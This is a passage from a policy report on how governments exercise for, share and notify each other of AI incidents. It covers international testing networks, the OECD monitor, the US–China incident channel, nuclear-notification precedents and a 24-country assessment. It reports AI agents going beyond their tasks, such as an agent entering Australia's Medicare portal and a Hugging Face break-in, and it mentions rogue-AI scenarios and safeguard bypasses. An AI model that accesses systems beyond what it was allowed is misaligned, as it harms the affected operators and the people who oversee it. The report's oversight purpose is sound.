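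Exercises also take modest effort. Not counting preparation, CISA's June 2024 exercise took about 200 hours of participants' time, or five weeks' work for one person. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects that damaging AI incidents may become persistent as agents spread. If so, planners would use what they learn from exercises many times.

This defence doesn't cover the most extreme proposals. Gruetzemacher wants robots to need regular cryptographic permission from people to keep working, and power systems to have manual shutdowns that no hacker can bypass. He also wants governments to make food and medical supplies robust enough to survive a deliberate shutdown of infrastructure. Food reserves and backup power would also help after a war or severe storm, so a government can justify them without deciding how likely a rogue AI is. A cryptographic lock on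 every robot would be much harder to justify that way.

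## Reports shared between countries

A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the most capable models, so emergency planners in most countries depend on what other governments tell them. AISI receives major American models before release, but most governments do not. They may not learn what a new model can do until local hospitals and criminals can already use it.

A test result from one country usually applies in others because the model is the same everywhere. If a trick gets past a model's safeguards in London, it will probably work in Nairobi too. Agents also cross borders without anyone planning it, as OpenAI's did when it entered Australia's Medicare portal. Eurasia Review points out that a developer, a foreign tester, a cloud company and a customer may all share one system, so a failure one of them finds may matter to the rest. Foreign users can also lose access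 suddenly. In June 2026, US export controls barred all foreign users, including those in allied countries, from two Anthropic models.

### What holds governments back

A report of a weakness can help an attacker as much as a defender. Suppose a government tester finds a flaw in software that water companies in 30 countries use, and no fix is ready. If each government has a 2% chance of leaking the report, independently of the others, there is a 45% chance that at least one leaks it. With five governments, the chance is about 10%. This is one reason officials share sensitive findings with only a few close allies, although doing so leaves other countries exposed for longer.

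Eurasia Review suggests sending confidential technical reports to regulators and affected operators and publishing a summary without the dangerous details. That would help most countries, but someone would still have to decide which governments to trust with the full version.

Confidentiality is another obstacle. Developers give AISI and CAISI their unreleased models voluntarily, so a tester that passed results abroad without permission might not receive the next model. Intelligence agencies worry that a warning about a foreign group could reveal how they were watching it.

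Rivalry between countries makes sharing reports harder. A government that admits an AI agent from its country broke into a foreign network has to hope that the other side believes it was an accident.

### What passes through the existing channels

The main body for joint testing is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. China is not a member. The UK became coordinator when the network changed its name, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

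The network ran joint tests in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. The February exercise examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). A filter that works in English may fail in another language, and planners in a country that tests only in English would not notice the failure.

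The July exercise on agents covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The EU's AI Office and two other members ran the cybersecurity part, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). AISI's list of nine participants does not include the United States.

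AISI says these exercises are meant to improve test methods. Common methods are valuable because a ministry can't interpret a foreign result without knowing the test conditions. But planners can't use the exercises to find out that a particular model has recently become dangerous.

Governments also publish advice together. In May 2026, six cyber agencies from five countries issued guidance on AI agents. A company that works in all five countries can follow one document, and other governments can use it too. Joint guidance suits settled advice better than urgent warnings because several agencies have to agree on the text. The May guidance came out two months before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so it could not include lessons from that case.

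The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which gathers cases from the world's news media and which anyone can search. In official notification, a government or company reports what it knows directly to the people affected. The monitor depends on news coverage instead, so it could not have listed the Medicare breach while only OpenAI knew about it. The OECD warns readers not to treat the entries as its official view.

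The monitor therefore suits research on broad trends better than emergency response. Eurasia Review notes that it is not a technical record of failures during private tests, and proposes a short standard form that countries could exchange. The form would state:

- what the agent was supposed to do, and with which tools
- what it did beyond that, and the evidence for it
- how the operator detected and contained it
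- what happened to anyone outside the organisation
- under what conditions the operator restarted the work

The form would also record what the agent did separately from what investigators think it intended. This would have been useful in July 2026, when Anthropic's first explanation of its models' behaviour turned out to be wrong.

### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

China and the United States first held high-level talks on the dangers of AI in 2023, and a US delegation went to Switzerland in 2024 hoping for progress. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then US national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability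 as "a trap". The two countries still agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng then took charge of a new dialogue as part of their trade negotiations. They held the first session in September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

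At the end of President Xi's visit to Washington that month, the two governments published nearly identical sentences on AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. Each records an agreement to set up a bilateral channel for what the White House calls "SI incidents" and China's State Council calls "AI incidents". Trump uses "SI" for AI in general, not only for a future superintelligence. Neither sentence defines an incident or names the office that would send or receive messages.

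Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Much of what the public knows about the American position comes from Bessent's speeches and interviews:

| Subject | In written statements | Said by Bessent |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Both governments agreed in September to set one up | It will let each side alert the other directly to serious incidents |
| Testing | China's account of the November talks contains a general pledge to cooperate on AI | He expects the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release |
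| Military use | Xinhua, China's state news agency, quoted Xi as saying that AI should remain under human control | Trump and Xi agreed that people must be involved in military decisions |

Bessent described the testing plans in a speech on 10 November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He announced the military agreement on television ten days later. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) presents his words alongside Xi's, which are much more general. Shortly after the talks, the US had not yet published its own account of them, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

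Bessent first said that the agreement between Trump and Xi called for people to be involved in "any military decisions" and then spoke of "major" operations, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second might not. Defence planners should treat the agreement as a statement of intent until they see it in writing.

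Public accounts up to 21 November describe plans for the incident channel, but none mentions a message sent through it. This is weak evidence that nobody has used it, because either government might keep a warning secret. The next session of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese newspaper site 聯合新聞網.

### What the channel would need

The United States and China first have to decide what to report. In Voice of America's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an American AI agent entered a Chinese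 health portal and copied some records, the US government would have to tell China under Triolo's trigger but might not under Chan's.

Triolo's trigger is better for preventing harm, because the owner of the portal could close the gap before anything worse happened. But it would produce many more messages, and each would reveal something about the sender's models.

Governments also can share only the incidents they know about. Triolo said that the US and China would first need to make their large AI companies report serious incidents at home. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in a Slovenian newspaper, finds that neither country's leading companies now supply the information the channel would need. No US federal law requires them to. China's government has much more power over its companies, but several agencies share the work and some lack technical skills.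 Many of the best Chinese specialists work at research institutes that can't demand a company's internal logs.

The receiving government also has to believe the sender. In RAND's exercises, players gave very different advice depending on whether they blamed China or a rogue AI. An early message saying "this is our agent, and we are trying to stop it" could prevent a dangerous mistake, but a government that had launched a deliberate attack could send the same message. Logs and technical details would make the claim easier to check, but they could expose company secrets.

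Trust between the United States and China was low in November. NDTV reported that the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and that China threatened countermeasures. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought September's modest results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow, VOA reported.

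### Lessons from hotlines and nuclear accidents

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after slow messages made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. They used it during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967 to explain what their navies were doing. The United States and China have had a telephone link between their defence ministries since 2008, but China declined a call from the US defence secretary in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

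A channel for sharing reports is useful only if someone answers it when relations are bad. Routine use would help, because technical staff who had already exchanged minor reports would know whom to ask for and what to send. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) also want the two governments to make a habit of talking before an emergency.

The rules for reporting nuclear accidents offer a stronger model. In April 1986 workers at a Swedish power station detected fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union had admitted the accident. Five months later governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which both China and the United States have joined. Members must notify countries that may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, when radioactive material from an accident has crossed or may cross a border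 in amounts that could affect safety in another country. They must give the time, place and nature of the accident.

An AI version of that trigger would cover any agent that has entered another country's systems or may be about to, without requiring proof of harm. It would have covered the Medicare breach. The US–China channel would not have helped Australia because it is bilateral.

Governments receiving a report about an AI incident would depend on the sender's honesty even more than they do after a nuclear accident. Sweden could measure radiation for itself, but a hospital that finds an intruder in its network may be unable to tell that it is an AI agent, let alone whose it is.

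### The 24-country assessment

Few countries have the arrangements needed to share AI incident reports with each other. In their November 2026 assessment for the World Internet Conference, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh found that six of 24 countries had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and seven had them for notifying other countries and holding joint exercises. By contrast, 14 had them for taking part in international bodies, setting common standards and sharing test methods.

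The researchers answered yes-or-no questions about each country, such as whether the law requires AI incident reports. They used the answers to place the country in one of five tiers on each of 22 indicators, and counted the top two tiers as relatively stable. They did not combine the results into a national ranking.

The conditions for the second-highest tier show what the two low figures mean:

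| Indicator | What a country needs |
|---|---|
| Incident reporting and near-miss sharing (6 of 24) | An official reporting channel, a formal duty to report, and a public record of officials receiving or handling a specific AI incident since 2024 |
| Cross-border notification and exercises (7 of 24) | Participation in a multinational exercise with an AI scenario since 2024, plus either an agreement to share AI risk information or a joint notice with a foreign institution |

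A country can reach that tier on the first indicator without collecting any reports of near misses, despite the indicator's name. On the second, a country that had only signed joint guidance like that of May 2026 would reach the middle tier. EU law counts once each for France, Germany and Italy, so the totals of six and seven may overstate the number of independent systems.

The assessment mainly measures whether arrangements exist, not how well they work. The top tiers require some record of action, but a country that took 84 days to pass on a warning could score as well as one that took a day. A "no" means only that the researchers found no evidence in their listed public sources.

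The cutoff was 31 August 2026, so the results also leave out the US–China channel and the American practices for agents published in October. The World Internet Conference is based in Beijing, and the contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Tencent, which have an interest in how governments regulate AI. But one of the two leaders works at the University of Cambridge, and some contributors come from British, French and other non-Chinese organisations. Outsiders can use the published scoring rules to repeat the assessment for a country they know well.

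Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommend specialist contact points in each country, agreed response deadlines and joint exercises. They cite a World Health Organization exercise of April 2026, which tested how information and staff would move between countries during a disease outbreak. The first AI exercise could be much smaller. AISI could pretend that one of its test agents had entered a hospital's computers in Kenya, which also belongs to the testing network, and time how long it took to reach someone there who could disconnect it.
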